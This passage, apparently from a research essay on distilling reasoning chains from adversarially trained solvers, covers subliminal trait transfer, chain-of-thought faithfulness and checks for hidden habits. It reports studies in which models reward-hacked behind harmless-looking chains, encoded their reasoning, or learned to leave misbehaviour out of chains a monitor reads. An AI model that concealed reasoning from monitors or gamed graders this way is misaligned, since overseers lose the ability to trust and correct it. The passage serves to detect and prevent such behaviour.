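A student of an adversarially trained solver starts from a pretrained base model, whereas the student in Lee and colleagues' experiments started from random weights. The base model lacks habits that only adversarial training produces, but its pretraining data included plenty of flattery, bluffing and legal argument, and it may need only a few examples to start using them. Lee and colleagues' teacher also no longer displayed the ability they wanted to remove. The solver still displays its habits in the text that the student copies, so only the filter can remove them before the student is trained. Finally, the experiments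 used small models and measured abilities, and it is unknown whether a disposition such as overclaiming would also fail to transfer to the student.

Starting from a base model of a different family would partly solve this, since it should block most subliminal transfer without the expense of pretraining. However, the solver's style would be further from that model's own, and the student would be harder to compare with the solver. The student would also still learn any visible habits.

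### Clear chains and faithful chains

Clear chains might make the student easier to supervise, since people and monitoring programs can read them for signs of bad intentions. This works only if the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The games that trade some accuracy for legibility make solutions easy to check, but a chain can be easy to check without being faithful.

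Converting chains can weaken the link between the reasoning a student writes and how it finds the answer. Suppose a solver finds the root of an equation by trying 1, 2 and 3, and a rewriting model replaces this search with a factorisation. A student that can't factorise may learn to find the root some other way and write something that looks like a factorisation before the answer.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined the individual steps of one student model for medicine before and after distillation, and found that its answers improved while its steps became less reliable. Hedging still helped identify weak steps within a chain, but it didn't reflect the overall decline, so a reader who relied on the student's tone would have missed it. The small models that Puduppully and colleagues trained often reached correct answers through invalid chains, particularly on harder problems,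 even with no opponent or monitor involved.

Students may learn more than wording, though the evidence is limited. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a DeepSeek model's chains and measured which sentences each model attended to most. The models' agreement rose on every reported measure, in one case from 0.70 to 0.78. But they already agreed substantially before fine-tuning, and attending to a sentence doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

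Selecting chains for their appearance could also make them less useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that training models to write shorter chains, use valid steps or follow a particular style might make the chains reflect the models' decisions less faithfully. Most of the evidence for such effects concerns RL. Puduppully and colleagues cite studies in which penalising bad reasoning led models to hack while writing harmless-looking chains, and penalising particular strings led them to encode their reasoning.

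Filtering chains before SFT is less dangerous because the student gets no feedback from the filter and can't experiment with ways to evade it. This protection disappears if the developer trains the solver on the filter's verdicts. A student could also learn concealment from the text of the chains. In another study that Puduppully and colleagues cite, models fine-tuned only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their chains. Records full of remarks about a judge might have a similar effect.

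Discarding a suspicious chain is therefore better than editing it. If a solver writes out a plan to gloss over a weak step and then follows it, deleting the plan leaves the student an example of glossing over a weak step without disclosing it.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In some of the RL for recent OpenAI models, however, graders had accidentally been shown the chains, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of whether this damaged monitorability. DeepMind's debate game also keeps the hidden reasoning private, though rewards for the solution still influence it indirectly. Scoring a chain slice by slice means grading the reasoning itself, which may make the chains sounder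 but makes them a worse choice for a student that people intend to monitor.

### Checks besides accuracy

As with accuracy, a developer should compare the student with the base model, when the base model can do the task, and with a student fine-tuned on chains from a solver trained without an opponent.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Search the chains for judges, critics, graders and tests | Mentions in problems that don't involve any |
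| Compare stated confidence with accuracy | Wrong answers that sound as certain as right ones |
| Measure length on easy problems | Longer chains with no gain in accuracy |
| Audit individual steps before and after training | More false steps despite more correct answers |
| Change a number halfway through a chain | The final answer stays the same, with no correction in the text |
| Set programming problems with a faulty test case | More special-cased code |
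| Ask for advice on unrelated subjects | More harmful or dishonest answers |
| Give the student a reason to misbehave while a monitor reads its chains | Misbehaviour that the chains don't reveal |

A developer can change a number in the student's chain to test whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a coat costs 80 dollars, and its price falls by 25% and then rises by 25%. The student's chain should contain the line "25% of 60 is 15" and lead to 75. The developer replaces 15 with 12 and lets the student continue. If the answer becomes 72, it depended on the written step. If the student explicitly corrects the mistake and answers 75, that is fine too. If it answers 75 without comment, the chain probably wasn't the source of the answer.

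For the last check, an average can hide the chains that are hardest to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes that any training meant to make chains easier to monitor should improve those chains too, and should not make the model better at manipulating its chain.

The developer should repeat the checks with the training prompt and with other prompts. The student that named wolves would have seemed almost normal without its usual system prompt. Detecting rare habits also takes large samples. If a habit doesn't appear in 300 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers.

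All these checks look for habits that somebody has thought of. Egan and colleagues designed a method for finding unknown ones. The teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and each one is used to fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change the weights in much the same way each time, while skills should vary with the task. The method therefore looks for directions with a large average change and a small variance:

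û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction and by 2, 10 and 6 in another. If the two directions vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the smaller but steadier change gets the larger value. The developer can then exaggerate that change and see how the model behaves. In tests with a Qwen model and prompted animal preferences, the exaggerated model began mentioning the animal in answers on other topics.

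For an adversarially trained solver, the datasets would have to cover more than mathematics, because otherwise skill at mathematics would look as consistent across them as a trait. The method also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait. A habit of writing for a judge might violate this assumption, because the solver learned the habit together with the mathematics.
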